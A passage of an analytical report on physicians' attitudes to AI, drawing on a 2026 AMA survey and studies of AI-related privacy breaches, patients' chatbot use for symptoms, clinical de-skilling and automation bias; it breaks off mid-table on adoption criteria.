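A smaller case in Washington State is closer to the Ana Ruiz example. *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news article, describes an employee of a state mental health facility who repeatedly used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries. The uploads included names, diagnoses and medications. The state wrote to the families of 12 patients, and a similar incident at a second facility involved four more.

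The same article reports that staff at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York put radiology data into AI tools in June 2026, against internal policy. The data contained no patient names but included record numbers and exam dates, so it was not de-identified. Weill Cornell discovered the uploads in September, 11 weeks after the last one.

Patient information can also reach an AI tool without anyone entering it. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) describes a breach at a Canadian hospital, which HIPAA does not cover. A physician who had left the hospital in 2023 installed Otter.ai, a transcription tool, on a personal device. His calendar still held an invitation to the hospital's liver rounds, so in September 2024 the tool joined the online meeting by itself and recorded a discussion of seven patients.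 It then emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to the 65 people on the invitation. The hospital learned of the recording only because of that email.

Contracted vendors have had larger breaches. Serviceaide, which sells AI agents, left a database of patient information from Catholic Health, a health system in Buffalo, New York, open to the public for nearly seven weeks in autumn 2024. Becker's Hospital Review's *Agentic AI data breach exposes 483,000 New York health system patients* reports that the breach affected 483,126 patients and that the exposed data included Social Security numbers and medical information. Serviceaide told patients that it found no evidence that anyone copied the data but couldn't rule it out.

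That is about 150 times as many patients as in the Johns Hopkins case, but the difference doesn't necessarily mean that physicians ranked the two kinds of tool wrongly. A vendor holds far more records than one employee can upload, so it can lose more in a single mistake. Staff uploads are also harder to detect, so the known cases are probably a small part of the total, whereas a vendor that discovers a breach is legally required to report it.

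### What enforcement looks like

Federal officials have not written separate privacy rules for AI. Paula Stannard, who directs the HHS office that enforces HIPAA, said at a conference in April 2026 that HIPAA's Security Rule should apply to AI as it does to any other technology. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026) reports that the office named missing business associate agreements as one of the main risks. A January 2025 proposal to update the Security Rule was still under review.

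Two settlements in 2026 show what a vendor can expect after a breach, though neither concerned AI. In March, HHS (2026) settled with MMG Fusion, a software company that served as a business associate, over a breach affecting 15 million people. The company paid $10,000, less than a tenth of a cent per person, and accepted three years of monitoring. The payment was that low because the government took the company's finances into account (Physicians Practice, 2026).

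In November four states settled with the Perry Johnson companies, whose businesses include medical transcription, over the theft of more than 13 million people's data in 2023. Smalley (2026), in *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack*, reports that the company must pay $300,000, and another $9.7 million if it fails to improve its security. The intruder used an employee's credentials, and the company had no second login check.

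### Is the fear of contracted tools overstated?

There is a reasonable case that it is. Hospitals already entrust patients' charts to record vendors, billing firms and transcription services under the same kind of agreement, and an AI tool adds one more company. The agreement restricts the reuse that free chatbots appear to allow by default. In all the staff incidents above, staff used a tool their employer had not approved. On this view, many of the 42% are worried about a practice that has been common in digital medicine for years.

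The counterargument is that each additional company holding patient data is another place where a breach can happen, and a contract does not make that company's servers secure. The sums that MMG Fusion and Perry Johnson have paid so far are unlikely to deter a large vendor. A contract may also not cover every feature of a product. OpenAI's agreement excludes some features of its HIPAA-eligible products, including an improved memory that draws on past chats. OpenAI turns these features off by default, but a hospital administrator can turn them on, and a physician may not know that they can't be used with patient information.

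Using patient recordings to train AI can be disputed even when the hospital chose the tool. A lawsuit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio alleges that Abridge, which also made the scribe in the Wisconsin trial, used recordings of visits to improve its products, and that the hospital did not properly obtain parents' consent. The parent who sued says nobody told them the tool was running. The hospital strongly disputes the claims, according to *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026). The outcome may depend on what the agreement permits and whether the vendor de-identified the recordings first, because the Privacy Rule does not restrict de-identified data. Lawyers at Morgan Lewis suggest that hospitals include limits on training and a right to audit the vendor in their agreements.

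So the physicians seem right to worry more about unapproved tools, since disclosing patient information to one is usually a violation in itself. The fear that data given to contracted tools will be casually reused seems overstated if the agreement forbids it, but few physicians have probably read theirs. The fear of a breach is well founded, though it applies to nearly every company that holds patients' records, whether or not it uses AI.

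## The patient-physician relationship and patients' own use of AI

After privacy, physicians were most pessimistic about their relationship with patients. Of the 1,603 who rated AI's expected effects, 38% thought it would help the relationship, 34% thought it would harm it, and the other 28% expected neither. TechTarget and Fierce Healthcare both read the chart this way, and the AMA describes the relationship as "net positive", which confirms that the larger figure is for physicians who expected AI to help.

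That description depends on a gap of four points. When two shares come from the same question, the margin of error on the gap between them is 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n). With shares of 0.38 and 0.34 and 1,603 respondents, the margin is 4.1 points, so even in a perfectly random sample the true gap could be zero. Rounding adds doubt, because the unrounded gap could be anywhere from three to five points. It would be safer to say physicians are evenly split.

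The American Medical Association (AMA) reported in 2025 that the share of physicians expecting AI to help the patient-physician relationship had risen from 34% in 2023 to 44% in 2024. By 2026 it had fallen six points to 38%, more than the 3.7 points that sampling error alone would explain. The AMA's 2026 report highlights a rise over the same period in the share expecting AI to help with cognitive overload, but doesn't mention the fall for the relationship.

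The AMA didn't ask physicians for their reasons. The shorter list of factors and the inclusion of partial responses may have contributed to the fall. Physicians may also have been thinking mainly of their own tools in 2024, while by 2026 more of them were also thinking of patients who arrive with a chatbot's answer. The question covered "tools using AI" in general, so respondents could have had either in mind.

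### Attention freed from typing

The strongest argument that AI helps the patient-physician relationship is that a physician who isn't typing can look at the patient. For *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) placed trained observers in the consulting rooms of nine clinicians at Singapore General Hospital, for one clinic session with an AI scribe and one without. Across 169 consultations, the clinicians looked at the patient for 69.6% of the visit without the scribe and 77.1% with it. In an 11-minute visit, that is about 50 more seconds of eye contact. Eight of the nine made more eye contact when they used the scribe.

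The clinicians were all experienced users of the scribe, and they chose which sessions the observers attended, so the average physician might gain less. Of 39 patients surveyed after visits with the scribe, 27 agreed that their physician had focused on them more, and none felt uncomfortable with it. But physicians could exclude patients they judged unsuitable for the survey, such as those who had just received a poor prognosis, and a physician's attention may matter most in those visits.

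Physicians interviewed for *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* similarly said they faced patients more, nodded more and felt less need to cut long stories short. One thought that patients with mental health problems felt "more heard". These are physicians' impressions, and patients' own ratings are less encouraging. In the single-group pilot described in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, patient satisfaction scores did not change. Frequent users of the scribe scored slightly higher on whether the provider listened, but the difference was not statistically significant. Scribes probably free some of physicians' attention, but it is unclear whether most patients notice.

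### How patients judge a physician who uses AI

Patients may also think less of a physician who uses AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults made-up advertisements for family doctors. One group's advertisements didn't mention AI. The other three groups saw nearly identical ones stating that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants then rated the doctor from 1 to 5.

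| Rating | AI not mentioned | Administration | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

All three kinds of AI use lowered every rating, with no significant differences among them. The effects were small, and the largest, on willingness to make an appointment, was about 0.4 standard deviations. The result for administrative AI matters most for current practice, because physicians use AI far more for paperwork than for diagnosis. But an advertisement is an unusual way to learn about a doctor's software, and a reader may wonder why the doctor mentioned it. A patient who has seen the same physician for ten years also knows much more about that physician than an advertisement can convey.

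In the first experiment of *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026), 489 people in Germany imagined being the patient in four eye consultations. The physician worked without AI for one group, with AI that only highlighted features in retinal images for a second, and with AI that also suggested a diagnosis for a third. Trust in the physician's decisions averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 when the AI only highlighted features and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. The first two averages did not differ significantly, so AI reduced trust only when it suggested a diagnosis.

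The second experiment, with 570 people, varied when the physician looked at the AI's output. Trust was 0.64 points lower when the physician looked at the AI's suggested diagnosis and the images together than when the AI only highlighted features. When the physician reached a view first and then checked the AI, the gap shrank to about 0.18 points and was no longer significant. In their comments, many participants worried that physicians would rely too heavily on the AI, and some suggested that physicians should commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

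Lower trust did not always make people less willing to follow the physician's advice. In the first experiment, willingness was about the same in all three groups, but in the second it was lower when the AI suggested a diagnosis. The participants were unlike most patients because their average age was about 25 and many were part-time students.

The two teams disagree about whether AI reduces trust when the physician still makes the decision. The difference may come from how much they told participants. Reis and colleagues said only that the doctor used AI, so participants had to imagine how, whereas Schaffernak and colleagues described a physician who still made the diagnosis. If this explanation is right, physicians could avoid much of the loss of trust by telling patients what the software does and by forming their own view before using it. Neither team studied real patients with their own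 doctors, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

### A third voice in the consultation

Patients can also use AI themselves. In interviews reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care*, patients worried about whom to believe if a physician and an AI reached different diagnoses. Their reasons for trusting the physician included interpersonal skills and knowledge of the patient's history. A few would trust the AI if it worked properly and had been trained on representative data, because they saw it as objective and up to date.

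People who have consulted a chatbot before seeing a doctor describe less conflict. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 Chinese adults who had done their own research with AI, then surveyed 546 others. Interviewees described using AI to judge how serious a symptom was, prepare questions and understand the physician's diagnosis afterwards. In the survey, people who rated the AI's explanations more highly reported taking a more active part in consultations and trusting physicians more. Each additional point in that rating, on a five-point scale, was associated with about a quarter of a point more trust in physicians, through a better understanding of the diagnosis and a sense that the AI had helped to confirm it.

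The survey can't show that AI caused the trust. Everyone in it used AI, so there were no non-users for comparison. People who give generous ratings may also have rated both the chatbot and the doctor highly. AI is most likely to have weakened the relationship with physicians among people who had recently relied on a chatbot instead of a doctor, but the survey excluded them by requiring respondents to have seen a health professional in the previous six months.

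Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* describes a Boston study in which 98 primary care patients talked to a chatbot up to five days before an appointment, while doctors watched the conversations live. Each patient's own doctor received the transcript before the visit. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), which tested Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE, found that patients' trust in AI rose after the conversation and stayed higher after they had seen the physician. This finding doesn't show whether their trust in the physician changed.

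### How many patients use AI, and how many mention it

The AMA asked 1,180 physicians about patients' own use of AI. No patient had ever told 29% of them about using AI, and only 8% said more than half of their patients disclose it, but 30% thought more than half probably use it. At least 22% of the physicians must therefore believe that most of their patients use AI but that no more than half disclose it.

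Polls of the public suggest that this 30% may be overestimating their patients' use of AI. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 32% of US adults had used AI for health information and advice, including 29% who had used it in the past year for physical health and 16% for mental health. PBS cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about two in ten adults said they get health information from AI chatbots at least sometimes, compared with about 85% from healthcare providers. Patients may use AI more than the average adult because they have more health questions, but it would be surprising if a majority of patients at most practices were using it in early 2026.

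If about a third of adults use AI for health, nearly every physician with a normal caseload has treated many users. That probably includes the 29% of physicians who have never heard a patient mention AI. Some of these physicians may work in specialties where they rarely talk with patients at length. Others may never have asked about AI, and the AMA did not report how many physicians do. A physician can't correct a chatbot's mistake without knowing that the patient has read it.

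The AMA also reports that 70% of physicians think patients' use of general-purpose chatbots for health information or decisions has a positive impact or no impact. The AMA doesn't publish the split between these two answers, so the figure could mean that most physicians see a benefit, or that a few do and most think chatbots make no difference.

### Which uses physicians want

The AMA also asked physicians how much they wanted patients to use AI for nine specific tasks. In the table below, the share with no strong feelings is 100% minus the shares for the other answers.

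| Task | Never | Rarely | No strong feelings | Sometimes | Definitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about medications and side effects | 9% | 8% | 15% | 39% | 29% |
| General health questions | 8% | 7% | 21% | 39% | 25% |
| Personalised questions about their own health | 14% | 10% | 21% | 36% | 19% |
| Reviewing their last visit note | 10% | 12% | 28% | 28% | 22% |
| Interpreting laboratory results | 21% | 16% | 20% | 30% | 13% |
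| Interpreting new symptoms before a visit | 21% | 14% | 25% | 30% | 10% |
| Second opinions on diagnosis or treatment | 22% | 18% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Interpreting radiology reports and images | 25% | 21% | 23% | 21% | 10% |
| Interpreting pathology results | 26% | 23% | 20% | 21% | 10% |

Physicians were most supportive of patients asking an AI about medications (68% sometimes or definitely want this) and general health (64%). They were most opposed to patients asking about pathology results, such as a biopsy report (49% answered never or rarely), and radiology (46%).

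The opening summary of the AMA's report gets this last result wrong. It states that nearly half of physicians "would never want" patients using AI to interpret radiology or pathology results, but only 25% and 26% chose "never" for the two tasks. The claim could be right only if it counted physicians who chose "never" for either task and almost none chose it for both, which is very unlikely for two such similar tasks. The AMA's press release goes further and describes nearly half as "strongly" opposed, although answering "rarely" does not indicate strong opposition. *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, repeats the stronger wording in its opening but also gives the correct figures for "never or rarely".

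The AMA concludes that many physicians prefer patients to avoid AI for tasks that require clinical judgement. "Many" is fair, but opponents clearly outnumber supporters only for radiology and pathology. Physicians are about evenly split on patients using AI for second opinions (40% against, 37% in favour), and slightly more support than oppose its use for laboratory results (43% to 37%) and new symptoms (40% to 35%). Physicians distinguish information from judgement, but they disagree about where the boundary lies.

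### Symptoms: what happens when people ask a chatbot

The largest of these studies gives physicians reason to worry about patients using chatbots to assess symptoms. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems to imagine having at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain each problem and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they would normally use, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

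When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

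In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out details needed for a correct answer. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations or more, but participants often failed to include it in their final answer. They had good reason to be unsure, since only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct. In one extreme case, two people described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

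These models date from 2024, and newer ones are far more capable. But greater medical knowledge alone would not solve the problem, because the old models could already name the conditions when given all the facts. Newer chatbots would need to ask better follow-up questions and give clearer answers. Participants were also imagining an illness from a written description. Someone who is actually ill can check their own symptoms to answer a question, but may also be frightened or confused.

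A test of a newer product, ChatGPT Health, also found dangerous errors. OpenAI launched this consumer health tool in January 2026. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, and compared its advice with physicians' judgements of each case's urgency. UNMC's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. It recommended evaluation within 24 to 48 hours for patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and for patients close to respiratory failure. It correctly handled classic emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions.

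*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) disputes how much such a test shows about chatbots in general. Its researchers ran the same published prompts on six leading models and found that 81.8% of the answers fell within the range physicians had judged correct. When they rewrote the cases as ordinary messages, accuracy was 84.7% for cases with objective data and 72.6% for cases with symptoms alone. With sparse descriptions, the errors shifted towards underestimating urgency.

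That last result fits what Bean and colleagues saw. Chatbots do worse when they have less information, and patients often leave things out. The AMA survey ratings don't match this risk well. More physicians want patients to use AI for new symptoms than oppose it, although a chatbot seems most likely to give false reassurance when a patient describes a new symptom incompletely. The AMA's wording may explain some of this, because it specified symptoms "prior to a visit", so the physician would still have a chance to catch the mistake. But not every patient makes that visit, and KFF found that younger adults were more likely than older ones to have used AI for health advice and then not followed up with a doctor.

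Other studies found benefits. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Xi, 2026) summarises research by Cotte and colleagues, in which a platform built specifically for assessing symptoms reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of healthcare. In the Boston study, AMIE's suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, although in up to six conversations they corrected the chatbot or supplied something it had missed. Google's parent company funded the study, which covered a single hospital and had no comparison group.

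These tools may get better results partly because they are designed to collect the facts, whereas people using a general chatbot have to know what to mention. AMIE took a full medical history, and symptom-assessment tools typically work through a series of questions. A patient at home also has no physician monitoring the conversation. The evidence therefore supports using AI to prepare for a visit more than using it to decide whether a visit is needed.

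Patients often use AI to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, which draws on the KFF poll, reports that 41% of people who used AI for health gave this as a reason. PBS reports that a small but significant share of respondents in a Gallup study used AI because healthcare was too expensive or inconvenient. For these people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be a web search or no advice at all. That doesn't make the chatbot a good substitute, since people who used their normal sources in the study by Bean and colleagues did at least as well as those who used a chatbot.

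### Results that arrive before the physician calls

US patients can often read their test results online before anyone has explained them, and some turn to AI in the meantime. In the KFF poll, 28% of those who used AI for health said one reason was that they received results before they could discuss them with a provider. KFF also found that 41% of these users, or 13% of all US adults, had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes, to an AI tool. Of those who had uploaded such information, 65% said they were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools.

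Physicians' opposition to AI for pathology and radiology seems most justified when a chatbot has to judge what a finding means for a particular patient. A chatbot can explain the phrase "atypical cells" in a biopsy report, but whether the finding is alarming depends on where the sample came from, why the physician took it and what earlier tests showed. The patient may not know all of this, and a chatbot that doesn't ask could wrongly frighten or reassure them.

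Explaining the words in a report is a more modest task. The American Academy of Family Physicians' blog post *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* criticises the use of chatbots for urgent problems but lists translating medical jargon, summarising test results and preparing questions for a visit among the low-stakes tasks where they can help. A written report also gives a chatbot more complete information than most people's descriptions of their symptoms, so some questions about results may be safer than questions about new symptoms. This is an inference, because the trials and triage tests above did not measure how well patients understand a pathology or radiology report with a chatbot's help.

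These studies tested diagnosis and urgency, so they provide no evidence on the use physicians like most, which is answering patients' questions about medications. Those questions range from whether a pill can cause a dry mouth to whether it is safe to stop taking a blood thinner. The AMA put them all in a single category, so its 68% figure can't show whether physicians would welcome a chatbot's answer to the question about blood thinners.

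## Loss of clinical skills

Physicians worry far more about trainees losing skills to AI than about losing their own. In the AMA survey, 1,163 physicians rated their concern that AI tools would lead to a loss of skills in current medical students and residents, in their colleagues and in themselves, from 1 (not at all concerned) to 5 (very concerned). The report doesn't give figures for the middle rating, so those below were calculated by subtracting the other ratings from 100%.

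| Whose skills | 1 or 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Somewhat or very concerned (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students and residents | 15% | 15% | 24% | 46% | 70% |
| Colleagues | 31% | 29% | 21% | 19% | 40% |
| Themselves | 49% | 23% | 16% | 12% | 28% |

Vanity may explain some of the gap between physicians' concern about colleagues losing skills and their concern about losing their own. But the median respondent works in a practice with 26 physicians, and could reasonably expect a few of them to lose skills while feeling safe personally.

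The widely quoted figure is 88%, the share who are "very, somewhat, or mildly concerned" about skill loss. Pennic (2026), in *AMA Survey*, calls it "staggering" without mentioning that it includes the mildly concerned. The AMA doesn't explain how it calculated the figure, which doesn't match any single row of the table. For students and residents, counting ratings of 3 and above gives 85%, and counting 2 and above gives 92%. The 88% is most likely the share who gave at least one of the three groups a 3 or higher. If so, it includes physicians who are mildly worried about students and residents but not at all worried about the other groups. 51% are at least mildly concerned about their own skills.

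The 70% are physicians who answered the survey and worry about medical students and residents, as O'Reilly reports. TechTarget wrongly attributes the concern to current medical students and residents themselves. The AMA did not survey medical students.

The AMA gives subgroup figures only for physicians' concern about losing their own skills. Among physicians with less than 10 years in practice, 35% were somewhat or very concerned, compared with 21% of those with more than 30. That gap would exceed sampling error even with only 100 physicians in each group. The share concerned was 34% in primary care, 25% in medical specialties and 24% in surgical specialties, and these differences are close to the limit of what chance could produce. The survey didn't ask for reasons, but younger physicians have had fewer years of unaided practice and have more of their careers ahead of them.

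### What "loss of skills" can mean

The AMA's wording fits students badly, because they can't lose a skill they haven't learned. Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, separates three problems:

- **De-skilling** is losing a skill one used to have. An experienced physician gets used to software that marks polyps and becomes worse at spotting them alone.
- **Never-skilling** is failing to acquire the skill. A resident who has always had the software never learns to search without it.
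- **Mis-skilling** is learning the tool's mistakes. A resident picks up from the software that a harmless fold of tissue is a polyp.

Experienced physicians are mainly at risk of de-skilling, and trainees of never-skilling. Mis-skilling could happen to anyone, but trainees have less knowledge with which to check the tool's output. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* gives the example of a resident planning treatment for a complex fracture. Normally the resident works out a diagnosis and a plan, and a senior surgeon then challenges the reasoning. If an AI classifies the fracture and recommends how to fix it, the resident may become good at verifying answers without learning to produce them.

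So the 70% probably reflects a fear of never-skilling, and the 28% a fear of de-skilling. The evidence for each is quite different.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of de-skilling comes from four Polish clinics that introduced polyp-marking software at the end of 2021. Because the clinics were taking part in a trial, the software was on some days and off others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) could therefore compare how the same 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI before and after they started using it on other days. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

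The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI software arrived. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did with the software off, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

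The main problem is that the patients changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists who needed a colonoscopy for other reasons. These diagnostic procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the heavier workload could have tired the endoscopists. This seems less of a concern, since at least some of the extra procedures replaced screening ones. The change in patients is harder to dismiss, because the reason for referral was unknown for 37% of them and the adjustment for age only separated those under 60 from the rest. However, the later group included more men, which should have raised the detection rate.

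A supplementary result from the study adds to the doubt. With the software on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, which is a simpler explanation than the endoscopists becoming less watchful even with the software's help.

The drop also varied between endoscopists and clinics. The five female endoscopists' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall fall, while the 14 men's decline of 2.9 points could be due to chance. The two clinics with the highest starting rates fell furthest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

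The secondary outcomes did not fall significantly, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) repeats another common objection, that they should have if skill had really declined. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, nearly the same proportion as the fall in the main measure. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, but these are so rare that the confidence interval includes a fall of almost half.

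Even if AI caused the drop, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose an ability in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. The study had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped distinguish these explanations. The difference doesn't matter to a patient whose adenoma goes unnoticed, but a lapse of attention should be much easier to reverse than a lost skill.

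### After the AI is gone

A newer study suggests that any such effect is temporary. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

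| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range, so a lasting loss that large looks unlikely here, although the two studies counted different types of growth.

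Both results can be right. The Polish endoscopists were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that de-skilling may fade once the tool is gone. A less reassuring possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never came to depend on the software, because it had not improved their detection rate while they had it.

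The less experienced group's result is harder to interpret because the last phase came on average 17 months after the first, and improvement from ordinary practice over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

### Trainees

Physicians' greatest worry is the one with the least direct evidence. Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, notes that nobody has yet shown that AI causes never-skilling in clinical trainees. The few studies of trainees are mostly encouraging, but they are small:

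- Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the later colonoscopies of six endoscopists. Those who had trained with AI did better than those who had trained without it.
- *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a randomised study of 12 radiology residents learning to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with software averaged 52 points afterwards, close to the 54 of those taught by an expert and well above the 38 of those who studied alone.
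- In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, 44 second-year students prepared for classes with and without a custom chatbot. They did clearly better in group discussions after using it, but a later test found no significant gain in what they remembered.

The pathology result points to the main difficulty, which is that people can do well with a tool without learning. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment outside medicine in which participants solved fraction problems, some of them with an AI's help for the first 12. Those with the AI solved more problems than the control group and skipped fewer, but once the researchers took it away, they solved fewer and gave up more often. Part of this gap could be an artefact, because the researchers excluded people who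 couldn't do basic fractions, and the AI may have helped some of these people avoid exclusion in one group only. The researchers ran a second experiment to address this. Still, solving fractions for a few minutes is very different from training as a resident, so the results may not apply there.

The effect on skills probably depends largely on what the tool does. The radiology and pathology tools were used to teach, while AI in a busy clinic mostly supplies answers. Laurah Turner, an associate dean at the University of Cincinnati quoted by Cottingham, sees de-skilling when AI replaces mental effort and hints of improvement when it requires effort. Her college uses AI exercises from the first year. Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore would wait until students have shown that they can reason independently, then have them find and correct an AI's errors before working with it. No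 long-term trial has tested either approach. Liu's seems the safer default for diagnosis, since a student who can't yet reason through a case is unlikely to catch a wrong answer.

### Following wrong advice

Physicians can also make errors while using an AI tool by accepting its bad suggestions, which researchers call automation bias. A trainee who did this would learn to repeat the tool's mistakes, although automation bias is not in itself a loss of skill.

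*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group saw error-free advice, while the other saw advice with serious errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. A newsletter by Patel gives average scores of 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. If the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, scores in those cases were about 23 points lower on average. Nearly all physicians in the AMA survey want more training in AI, but this trial suggests that a short course won't be enough to protect them from flawed AI advice.

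The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have done alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes another trial in which physicians seem to have made the opposite mistake and ignored good advice. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, about the same as the 74% of those without it, although the model scored 92% by itself.

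Experience appears to reduce automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, the odds of this bias were about a tenth as high at the higher level of training as at the lower level. The residents read written descriptions instead of images, and because the sample was so small, the true effect could be much smaller. Still, the result supports the survey respondents' view that trainees are more vulnerable.

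### Skills that could safely lapse

Some physicians reply that losing a skill is not always bad. Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, says in AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?* that he can no longer read a map, "and that's fine". Grover argues that insisting on manual performance is inefficient where a safe, regulated and automated alternative exists. Grover asks which skills to let go, which to keep at a safe minimum, and which new ones physicians need to oversee AI.

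This is a good argument, but it only works if patients do better with the tool than they did before it was introduced. Breast screening comes closest to meeting that condition. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and had 44% less reading to do. If radiologists there became somewhat worse at reading alone, the women screened might still be better off. The Polish clinics are a poor example because their detection rate with AI was lower than their old rate without it.

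The tool also has to be available when it is needed. A clinic can postpone a routine colonoscopy if its software fails, but an emergency department can't make a patient with chest pain wait until a cyberattack is over. And someone has to be able to tell when the tool is wrong, because a missed adenoma may not come to light for years. If physicians are meant to catch the software's errors, they have to keep the skill of diagnosing without it.

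Hospitals would therefore need to measure how well physicians perform unaided, since the AMA survey asked about worry and didn't measure performance. Wachter points to airline pilots, who must pass simulator tests every six months so that autopilot doesn't erode their flying skills. He suggests building AI tools that sometimes test or coach the physician before giving an answer. The Polish clinics already had a crude test of unaided performance, because their software switched off automatically on some days, leaving a record of what the endoscopists found without it.

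## What physicians want before adopting a tool

The AMA also asked 1,490 physicians to rate how important 21 attributes were "in facilitating the adoption of tools using AI" in their practice, from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (very important). It published detailed ratings for four of the attributes. In the table below, the share who chose 3 is again the remainder.

| Attribute | 1 or 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Important (4 or 5) |
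|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted entity validates its safety and efficacy, with monitoring over time | 4% | 8% | 22% | 66% | 88% |
| The physician's own practice or hospital and the vendor of its electronic health record (EHR) assure data privacy | 4% | 10% | 16% | 70% | 86% |
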